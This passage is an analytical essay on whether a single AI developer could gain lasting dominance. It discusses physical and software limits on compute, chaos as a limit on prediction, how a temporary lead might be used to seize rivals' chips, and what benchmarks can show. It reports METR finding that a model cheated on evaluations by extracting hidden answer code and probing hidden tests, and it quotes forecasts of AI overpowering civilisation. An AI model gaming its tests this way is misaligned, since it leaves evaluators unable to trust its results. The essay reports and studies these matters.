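The figure of 10 erasures per operation is a guess, and probably too low for ordinary circuits. A conventional multiplier passes its inputs through hundreds of logic gates, many of which discard information. If the best practical circuit erased 1,000 bits per operation, the room for improvement would shrink to 4.5 orders of magnitude. The calculation also leaves out the energy a chip uses to move data to and from memory.

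The starting point is rough too. In the discussion of his forum post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, Vladimir Nesov gives figures that imply about 5 × 10^12 operations per joule for a rack of Nvidia's GB200 chips and about 10^13 for its successor, Rubin. Both figures are for 4-bit numbers, which take less energy to process than 8-bit ones. But an error of this size would change the answer by less than a factor of ten.

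Most of the 6.5 orders of magnitude would require kinds of chips that nobody makes today. Forethought cites an Epoch AI estimate that current chip technology could become only about 200 times more efficient, or slightly more than two orders of magnitude.

However, Landauer's limit applies only to operations that destroy information, so it may not limit every computer. When a computer adds 3 and 5 and keeps only the 8, it can't recover the original numbers. If it also keeps the 3, it can recover the 5. A *reversible computer* would keep enough information at every step to run the calculation backwards. It could then return its memory to its starting state without erasing information, though it would need extra steps and storage. Such a machine could in principle exceed 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, but Forethought doesn't estimate by how much.

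The estimates of how far chip production could grow are based on energy supply. AI chips were using about 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the world's electricity when Forethought made its estimate. Forethought assumes that this share could rise a hundredfold and that solar power on Earth could increase the total energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together, these increases would multiply the energy available to AI chips by 300,000, or between five and six orders of magnitude. Capturing the rest of the sun's output would multiply it by another billion.

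But chips spread around the sun would not work together like chips in one building, because a signal takes about 17 minutes to cross the Earth's orbit. The last nine orders of magnitude would therefore support an enormous number of separate AIs more readily than one enormous AI.

### The software figure

The software estimate starts from the human brain. If a brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second, it performs about 10^24 in 30 years of learning. Forethought assumed that training GPT-6, then still a future OpenAI model, would take 10^29 operations. If each of those operations were as useful as one of the brain's, training GPT-6 would take 100,000 times as many operations as a person's learning. Matching the brain's efficiency would then improve training efficiency by five orders of magnitude.

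The brain is unlikely to be the best possible learner. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, guess how much various improvements on it might be worth:

| Improvement on human learning | Possible gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Far more data for a brain of the same size | 10 to 100,000 times |
| More of the time spent on relevant study | 3 to 10 times |
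| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 times |
| A fundamentally better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times |
| Better communication between copies | 3 to 10 times |

Multiplying the low guesses gives a gain of about 7,000 times, and multiplying the high ones gives about 90 trillion, or roughly 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden lower the top of the range to 10 because 14 seems extreme and some items may overlap. Adding the five orders of magnitude between GPT-6 and the brain gives a range of 9 to 15, and Forethought's figure of 12 is the midpoint.

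The first row contributes most to the uncertainty. It relies on a rule of thumb that language models should be trained on about 20 pieces of text for every adjustable number in the model. The brain has perhaps 10^14 connections, and Davidson and Houlden count only one piece of data per second over 30 years, or about 10^9, so by that rule the brain has had far too little training. But nobody knows whether the rule applies to brains, and a person's eyes alone take in much more than one piece of data a second.

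In the LessWrong discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson says he got these numbers by asking people to guess the size of the gains and having others review the results. He calls the estimates "especially speculative" and accepts that the true range of uncertainty is much wider. Past progress offers little support for the largest figures. Epoch AI found that training a model as good as GPT-2 became about a hundred times more efficient in three years, but has found no examples of much larger gains over any period.

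### What GPT-6 used

Now that GPT-6 exists, it is possible to check one of Forethought's assumptions, that training compute would increase as much from GPT-4 to GPT-6 as it did from GPT-2 to GPT-4. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 without disclosing how many operations its training took. But PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) quotes the company's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that its training was the first run on more than 100,000 chips. The run lasted 90 to 120 days, according to Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026).

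Each of these chips can perform at most about 2.5 × 10^15 16-bit operations a second. If OpenAI got 40 percent of that, 100,000 chips would have performed between 8 × 10^26 and 10^27 operations. Using 8-bit numbers for much of the work could have roughly doubled the total. Nesov estimates 1.3 × 10^27 operations for the initial training of the largest models of 2026. GPT-6 therefore probably used about a hundredth as many operations as Forethought assumed.

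Each GPT model before GPT-5 was roughly a hundred times larger than the one before it, and continuing that trend would have required 10^27 operations for GPT-5, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Instead, OpenAI used less computing for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, as Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* explains. GPT-6 has now reached about the scale once expected of GPT-5.

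A training run of 10^29 operations may be several years away. Epoch AI finds that the computing used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, another hundredfold increase would take about three years. Nesov expects runs of 2 × 10^28 operations in 2028 and 2.2 × 10^29 only in 2031.

If Forethought's calculation used 10^27 operations instead of 10^29, the gap between GPT-6 and the brain would shrink from five orders of magnitude to three, and the software total would fall from 12 to 10. The smaller training run would leave less room for software improvement because software efficiency measures how much a system learns from each operation. A system that matched people after 10^27 operations would be closer to the brain's efficiency than one that needed 10^29.

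The correction assumes that GPT-6's operations are as useful as the brain's, which nobody has shown. Davidson and Houlden instead estimate how far software will be from its limits when AI can replace every human researcher at an AI company. They suppose that training such an AI will take about 10^28 operations, and they put the gap at 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. Even the low end, a factor of a million, would leave a great deal of room to improve on the software of the first fully automated researcher.

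### Effective compute is not capability

Effective compute measures what goes into an AI, not how much better the AI becomes, which varies from task to task.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, has guessed what a millionfold increase might be worth in AI research. Davidson and Houlden use his guess in an example that starts with 30,000 AIs, each as good as a top human expert and thinking 30 times faster. After the increase, there are 30 million AIs thinking 120 times faster than a human, and each one's lead over the top expert is about three times that expert's lead over a median one. Governments would take such a workforce seriously, but the individual AIs have not become a million times faster or more skilled.

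A shortage of training text can also limit the gains from extra computing. Nesov expects a leading model in 2028 to use 15 times as much computing in its initial training as one in 2026. A more efficient design would double the effective increase to 30 times. But he thinks developers will have less than a quarter of the text they would ideally use, which might reduce the gain to 20 times. He expects the shortage to be worse by 2031, and ability to improve less from 2028 to 2031 than from 2026 to 2028. If he is right, returns will diminish noticeably while computing is still more than 20 orders of magnitude below Forethought's limit. He adds that a new algorithm could overturn such predictions at any time.

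Money is also likely to limit growth before physics does. *Slowdown After 2028* considers training systems that cost $140 billion each. Once developers could no longer increase their budgets, the computing available for training would grow only about 1.4-fold a year. The previous 2,000-fold increase took six years, and another would take 22 at the slower rate.

Davidson and Houlden build a slowdown into their model of automated research. In their median case, *r*, the returns to research, starts at 1.2 and falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limit. Once software is a sixth of the way there, counted in orders of magnitude, *r* drops below 1 and each doubling takes longer than the last. Halfway to the limit, each doubling takes 15 percent longer than the one before, and nine tenths of the way there, more than four times as long. They acknowledge that the steady fall is a simplification.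 Returns might stay high until software was close to the limit, or collapse much earlier.

### Why better measurement buys so little prediction

Some abilities have limits that no amount of computing can overcome. The best-understood examples involve *chaotic* systems, in which small errors grow exponentially. Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson argue in *Superintelligence is not omniscience* that this error growth limits how well even an arbitrarily intelligent system could predict the future.

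Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every *d* days. If the initial error is *e* and the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches *E*, it stays useful for

*d* × log₂(*E* / *e*) days

Measuring a thousand times more accurately makes *e* a thousand times smaller. Since 2^10 is 1,024, this extends the forecast by almost exactly ten doubling times. If errors double every day, a thousandfold improvement in the instruments adds ten days to the forecast, and a millionfold improvement adds 20.

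*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) demonstrates this with a simple rule that squares a number, subtracts 1.9, and repeats with the result. Starting from 0.5, the numbers jump around between −2 and 2 without ever settling into a pattern. If they represent an object's position in metres, one per second, and the initial measurement is wrong by a ten-billionth of a metre, predictions fail after 49 seconds. With a measurement a million times more accurate, they fail after 74 seconds. Even with an instrument accurate to 10^-35 metres, about the smallest length with any meaning in current physics, they would fail after about two and a half minutes.

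Weather is even harder to predict because errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large storms, so each improvement in measurement extends the forecast by less than the one before. If successive improvements added eight days, four days, two days and so on, the total would never exceed 16. Researchers cited in the 2020 paper put the limit for local forecasts at 15 or 16 days, however good the data.

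The paper concludes that superintelligent machines may be only slightly better than people at predicting and planning, if they are better at all. It also offers evidence from chess, where a program must search a rapidly branching tree of possible moves. The researchers had the chess program Stockfish examine more and more positions in each of 100 half-finished games. Beyond about half a million positions, doubling the number examined changed the chosen move only about 5 percent of the time.

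This experiment only gave one program more computing power, so it didn't test what a better program would do. According to the paper, AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned to judge positions with a neural network, decisively beat Stockfish in a long match. A small advantage can also make a large difference in a contest. The paper's own estimate is that a player who finds a better move 5 percent of the time, and never a worse one, would win 60 to 70 percent of games. Similarly, a trader who can see five seconds further ahead than everyone else can dominate a market.

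### Steering without predicting

Readers of Heninger and Johnson's post replied that an agent can control a system without predicting it. People can't forecast the weather a month ahead, but they build houses that shelter them whatever the weather. An expert pinball player can't predict the ball's whole path, but keeps the ball in parts of the table where the next shot is manageable.

A system that frequently corrects its errors needs very little foresight. Suppose an error in an object's position doubles every second. Predicting the position an hour ahead would require reducing the initial error by a factor of 2^3600, a number with more than a thousand digits. But a controller that measures the position to within a millimetre every three seconds, and cancels the error it finds, keeps the error within eight millimetres. Because small differences grow so quickly, long forecasts fail, but a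 well-timed nudge can have a large effect.

However, another reader pointed out that a controller can steer a chaotic system only while connected to it. Opponents who can react faster than the AI may also be able to cancel its interventions with much less intelligence. Opponents can also make some of their choices at random. A navy that picked its patrol routes by rolling dice would be unpredictable to any AI that could not see the dice, although the navy's opponent, if strong enough, could guard every route.

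Chaos in the human brain might give people similar protection. Heninger and Johnson think some important aspects of human behaviour are probably inherently unpredictable, which would make it harder for an AI to control a person precisely for a long time. One reader was not reassured, since many people already manipulate others very well. Manipulating someone doesn't require predicting exactly what they will think days later.

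We also can't infer much from a limit on prediction about how far an AI could surpass humans. One reader imagined an AI that could do the work of 10 trillion unusually smart people, each thinking at 100 times normal speed and equipped with a robot body. Like humans, it could not forecast next month's weather, but it would plainly be far more capable than humanity.

Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar argument in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on their book's website. Transistors can switch billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times. If it took 1,000 transistor steps, one after another, to do the work of one neural spike, a machine could still think 10,000 times faster than a person. They add that being far superior in one or two respects might be enough to give an AI a decisive advantage. If so, a physical limit would not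 protect humans, because an AI could overpower them long before it came near the limit.

This is a good reply to people who hope that physics will keep AI from becoming dangerous. It doesn't support the exclusion claim, because the same physics applies to every developer's AI. If transistors let the leader's system think 10,000 times faster than a person, they let the follower's system do the same.

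### Near the limit or far below it

Better technology alone does not permanently exclude rivals, whether the leader's system is far below the physical limit or near it. If it is far below, a more capable system is possible, and physics does not prevent a rival from building it. If it is near the limit, the leader can hardly improve it any further and followers can approach the same level, so any lasting advantage must come from having more resources or from using force.

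But a leader could spend a long time between these two situations. Suppose two developers start level, with equal numbers of chips, and software can improve by 12 orders of magnitude. The leader gains three orders of magnitude a year and the follower gains two.

| Year | Leader's gain | Follower's gain | Leader's advantage in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 100 times |
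| 4 | 12 | 8 | 10,000 times |
| 5 | 12 | 10 | 100 times |
| 6 | 12 | 12 | none |

The leader is at least 100 times ahead for three years, from year 2 to year 5. If both progressed at a tenth of the speed, the leader would be that far ahead for 30 years. The leader's rate in the table is fast but not absurd. Effective compute for training has recently grown about tenfold a year, and Davidson and Houlden think automated research would more likely than not produce more than three years of such progress in one year. They do not predict that this pace would last four years.

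A leader that used those years to seize its rivals' chips or shut down their laboratories could prevent them from catching up in year 6. The dilemma therefore doesn't refute the exclusion claim, but it does show that a leader has to use a temporary technical lead to gain some other advantage before the lead runs out. The time available depends on how far away the limit is and how quickly both sides approach it. If the limit is close, followers can catch up before the gap grows very large.

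After year 6, the leader could still stay ahead by having more resources. If both sides had perfect software but the leader had ten times as many chips, it would have ten times the effective compute for as long as it kept that advantage. Whether that was enough to control the follower would depend on the contest. The extra compute might be decisive in a financial market but useless against nuclear submarines.

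Davidson and Houlden estimate that better software could raise capability by a further 6 to 16 orders of magnitude with a fixed amount of training. They think software could reduce the computing needed to train an equally capable system by much less, because at some point there is too little computing to learn anything complicated. A hidden project with only a handful of chips might therefore never match the original winner. That would make exclusion easier to enforce, since the winner could ignore computers below the minimum size once it knew what that was.

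The leader's distance from the limit will also vary from task to task. It might already forecast local weather about as far ahead as anyone ever could, while its chip designs are still a million times less efficient than physics allows. A follower could then match its forecasts within a few years and, with enough time and resources, surpass its present chip designs.

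## What tests and forecasts can show about a top system

A developer could show that its new AI was the best in the world by testing it against all the others. To show that nobody could ever build a better one, the developer would need to know about systems that nobody has designed, which it can't test. This ceiling claim is a *universal negative*, a statement that nothing in a certain class has a certain property. Testing worse systems can't prove it, however many are tested, though a single better system would refute it.

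A proof or a law of physics can sometimes rule out every case at once, as with the mail sorter, but nobody has a comparable argument for a broad ability such as scientific research. The evidence would therefore mostly be failed attempts to build something better.

The more likely an attempt to build a better system was to succeed, the more its failure suggests that no better system is possible. Suppose an observer thinks there is an even chance that a better system is possible, and that if it is, each attempt has a 20 percent chance of finding it. After one failure, the observer should put the chance that nothing better is possible at about 56 percent, and after ten independent failures at about 90 percent. But if ten laboratories all try variations on one method, their failures are not independent, and together they may provide little more evidence than a single failure.

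AI companies have had trouble establishing negative claims much narrower than the ceiling claim, which says that nothing more powerful could be built. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, a Transformer article by International AI Safety Report authors, describes how several companies added safeguards to their latest models. The companies could not prove that the models were dangerous, but they could not rule out that the models would help someone make biological weapons. Each company had only to assess a single finished model, which it could question as often as it liked, while the ceiling claim covers every model that anyone could ever make.

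### The best of the systems tested

Tests can support the more modest claim that one system did best among those tested. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, November 2026) introduced a set of difficult work tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, finance and law. Tamindir's Turkish report on the results, *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, says that 20 models were given up to eight hours for each task. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 12 percent, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9 percent and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 9.6 percent.

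Safety filters, which stop a model from helping with dangerous requests, held back Opus 5.5 and Astra in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. Without those three fields, Astra ranks first. The full ranking is a better guide for customers, who have to use the models with the filters on. Someone worried about dominance would care more about what the models can do without them, since a developer can presumably switch off its own filters.

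The ranking also doesn't show how far apart the models are in any sense that matters for a contest, and the dominance claim is about the size of a lead and its consequences. A one-point lead on GDPx might reflect a trivial difference or a very important one.

The newest model need not be the best either. In *AI #197*, from early December 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz called GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model. He found it more intelligent but less useful in many ways, and mostly kept using Claude Opus 5.5.

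### When models pass the hardest tasks

Every model scored zero on GDPx's law tasks, so the test can't rank them on legal work. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* notes that the same problem occurs at the top of a scale, where a very good model and an extremely good one both score 100 percent. Models improve so quickly that they spend little time in the middle, where a test can distinguish between them. In September 2026, Epoch AI declared the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, *saturated*, meaning that the best models had reached the top of the scale. A later model can't beat a perfect score even if it is more capable.

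METR's time horizons have no upper limit, because a task can always be longer. METR gives a model many tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled people to attempt most of them too. It then fits an S-shaped curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time the task takes a person. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, though according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, people often mistake it for the length of time an AI can work alone. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

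The scale has no upper limit, but METR has a limited supply of long tasks. To find where a model's success curve crosses 50 percent, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes METR's set of 228 tasks, of which only 31 take a person eight hours or more. Solving three more of those 31 raises a model's success rate on them by about ten percentage points.

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's task set. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. It was clearly better than earlier models, but nobody could tell by how much. In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

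Researchers can write harder tests, but *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* argues that these get more expensive as AI improves. In 2024, many academics were shocked that GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, had cost about $100,000. Comparing AI with experts on a month-long task takes a month of an expert's time for each human attempt.

In November 2026, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two examples. In one, models designed new tests of AI, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Like GDPx, these tasks left plenty of room for improvement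 two months after the best models had exhausted FrontierMath's hardest tier.

### One model, several scores

A test measures a model together with its *harness*, the software that presents the task to the model, manages its memory and carries out its actions. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of how efficiently AI learns to solve unfamiliar puzzles, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with a neutral harness and 99.9 percent with one that rival developers cannot use, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Both scores date from the day of Astra's launch, so the model did not improve in between.

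If a better harness can add 37 points, a low score may only mean that nobody has found the right harness yet. A test can show that a model is able to do something, but it is much weaker evidence that the model can't, so testers can be unsure of the limits of even a finished model.

Scoring rules can matter even more. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it slipped code into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests METR would use to check its work. METR calculated the model's horizon in three ways.

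| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | not stated |

The last estimate is about 24 times the first. If horizons double every four months, as METR's chart suggested, a factor of 24 equals about a year and a half of progress.

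METR normally counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for an employer who wants working software. In a conflict, nobody enforces the rules, and a system that finds a flaw in its test may also find one in a rival's network. But finding an answer that someone left in the wrong place is no evidence that the model could have done 270 hours of work without cheating. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded from the long-term trend, and from other test results that OpenAI shared, that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones.

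Horizons also depend on the type of task. METR (2026), a METR researcher's note on the limits of the method, reports that horizons for mathematics are similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. The note adds that it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10 or 20 percent ahead of the previous best.

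Nathan Witkin thinks METR's chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers or endanger humanity. His *Against the METR graph* lists differences between METR's tasks and real work that METR acknowledges. A computer can score every task automatically, few tasks have penalties for mistakes, and none involves other agents, although competing with others probably makes a task harder. The absence of other agents is a serious problem for using time horizons as evidence of dominance. A model might complete a month-long programming project when nobody interferes but fail when a rival is trying to break into its computers.

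### Models the public has not seen

A ranking of public models leaves out models that developers haven't released. METR warns readers not to treat its list of time horizons as a complete record of the most capable models. It doesn't have time to test every release, and it publishes its results only after a model becomes public.

In November 2026, METR published a report on Anthropic after an 11-week investigation inside the company. The report identified three unreleased models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement) that all three are better than any model the public has seen. OpenAI also had an unreleased model, and in October it published mathematics that the model had produced.

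These hidden models change how fast progress appears to be, as well as who leads. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in pace. With the internal models included, METR estimates that Anthropic's test scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

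METR could count these models only because Anthropic gave it access, and it had to publish its report with most of the important evidence redacted. Even invited testers may have little time. METR (2026) ran five tasks over ten business days when it evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before release. Establishing which AI is the best in existence would require similar access to every developer in the world, including any whose projects are secret.

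### Reading a limit from a curve

If AI progress slowed, forecasters might try to estimate where it would stop by fitting a curve to the data. Growth towards a limit often follows a *logistic curve*, which looks exponential at first and then levels off. METR doesn't fit such a curve to its time horizons because it has seen no evidence of a slowdown. Without a slowdown, small differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the limit.

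For example, suppose two quantities start at 1 and almost double every year at first, but one has a limit of 1,000 and the other 1 million.

| Year | Limit of 1,000 | Limit of 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 32 |
| 7 | 114 | 128 |
| 10 | 506 | 1,023 |
| 15 | 970 | 31,728 |

After five years, the two curves are only 3 percent apart, although one has a limit a thousand times higher than the other. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5 to 66 hours, is far too wide to reveal such a small difference. The curves become easy to tell apart only around year 10, when the lower one is already halfway to its limit.

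Researchers know the pace of past growth much better than they know the time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, but a systematic error in the human times could put the horizons off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), random errors in the task lengths may have inflated the horizons of the best models. One correction lowers them by about 30 percent, although METR can't rule out anything from no reduction to 60 percent.

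A curve may also flatten for reasons unrelated to any limit on what is possible. Systems may already score near the test's maximum, or developers may have run short of chips or agreed to slow down. In 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called on all the leading laboratories to slow down voluntarily, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him.

### What the forecasts are about

Many prominent forecasts give a date for some milestone. The AI Futures Project, led by Kokotajlo, estimates, for example, when AI will be able to do all AI research without people. It moved its estimates earlier after METR's report on Anthropic. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks it was right to move them earlier. Unlike the AI Futures Project, he puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 a little below 50 percent.

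Either of them could be right about the date even if no developer becomes dominant, since several might reach the milestone within weeks of one another. Rapid growth wouldn't imply dominance either, because a follower that improves at the same rate stays the same number of months behind.

Forecasts of an AI takeover come closer to the dominance claim. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, who expects that if AI went through a feedback loop of self-improvement, the resulting systems could "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict". Her forecast is about a conflict between AI systems and people. It doesn't predict that one of those systems would overpower the others.

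Mother Jones also quotes Paul Christiano, now a member of OpenAI's board, who sees a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people, or someone or something will overthrow the government. Neither event would require a single AI to defeat all its rivals. The magazine calls that timeline an outlier and reports that most people who fear such extreme risks expect them in a few years rather than a few months.

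Kokotajlo's 2019 estimate of 30 percent or more concerns a single project's decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to dominate. If a project had that ability but never used it, nobody could easily check whether he had been right. A forecast that nobody will ever build a better system is even harder to score, because someone could always build one later and prove it wrong.

### Why forecasters disagree

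Some disagreement is about definitions. Mowshowitz complains that people who argue about "timelines" often have different milestones in mind. An AI that can do all AI research might still be unable to do every task people do on computers, and neither ability is the same as taking control of the world.

Forecasters also base their predictions on different parts of the past. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027 because spending on *reinforcement learning*, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, would grow more slowly. Developers could increase this spending very quickly while it was a small part of their budgets, but not once it had become a large part.

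Going from a 12-hour horizon to 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work, takes a little over two years if the horizon grows tenfold a year and more than four and a half if it grows threefold. Mistakes about the starting point matter much less: if the true horizon is 2.3 times shorter than METR thinks, tenfold growth reaches 2,000 hours only about four months later.

Even a correct extrapolation may apply only to some kinds of work. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, the three measures that show an acceleration are concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have deliberately worked on these fields, and reinforcement learning is easier there because computers can check the answers. People who expect the gains to carry over to work that is hard to check, such as choosing a research direction, tend to forecast earlier dates than people who don't.

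Bottlenecks are another source of disagreement. METR saw no evidence at Anthropic of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress, but Anthropic redacted that part of the analysis, so outsiders can't check it. The best published evidence is about OpenAI, whose *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's AI agents succeed in 79 percent of attempts to monitor training runs, 35 percent of attempts to launch them, and 25 percent of attempts to write code for running finished models. If all three tasks are necessary, people will still have to do much of the work on the last two.

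Optimists and sceptics can also read the same figures differently. Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model were, by their own estimate, about 12 times as productive on average, but the company's progress had only about doubled in speed. A sceptic could conclude that most of the extra work runs into a bottleneck. However, staff were rating a very recent model, and the doubling is an average over a year in which they mostly had weaker ones, so some of the effect may not have appeared in the test scores yet.

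### How recent forecasts have turned out

Some forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* revisits predictions for the rest of 2026 that its author, now at METR, made on 14 January. By February, those about software engineering already seemed much too conservative. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to make AI research 1.15 to 1.3 times faster in 2026, whereas METR's best estimate for Anthropic in October was about 2 times. But METR's range is 1.3 to 3, so its low end equals the top of Greenblatt's forecast.

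Other forecasts have overestimated AI progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Both *AI 2027* (the AI Futures Project's first scenario) and extrapolations of METR's chart predicted that AI would by now complete much longer tasks than it does in those companies. Naam finds that the gap is growing. Between June and October 2026, the length of tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly than either predicted.

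OpenAI's figures at lower success rates are less discouraging. In March, its agents succeeded in 23 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. By October, they succeeded in 35 percent of tasks that would take four to eight hours. The length of task they could complete 23 percent of the time had therefore more than doubled in seven months. The length of task that agents can occasionally complete may be growing much faster than the length they can complete reliably.

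*AI 2027* has been wrong in both directions. By Naam's comparison, its predictions about the length of real tasks were too high. But Mowshowitz says the twofold acceleration METR found at Anthropic came several months earlier than the scenario predicted.
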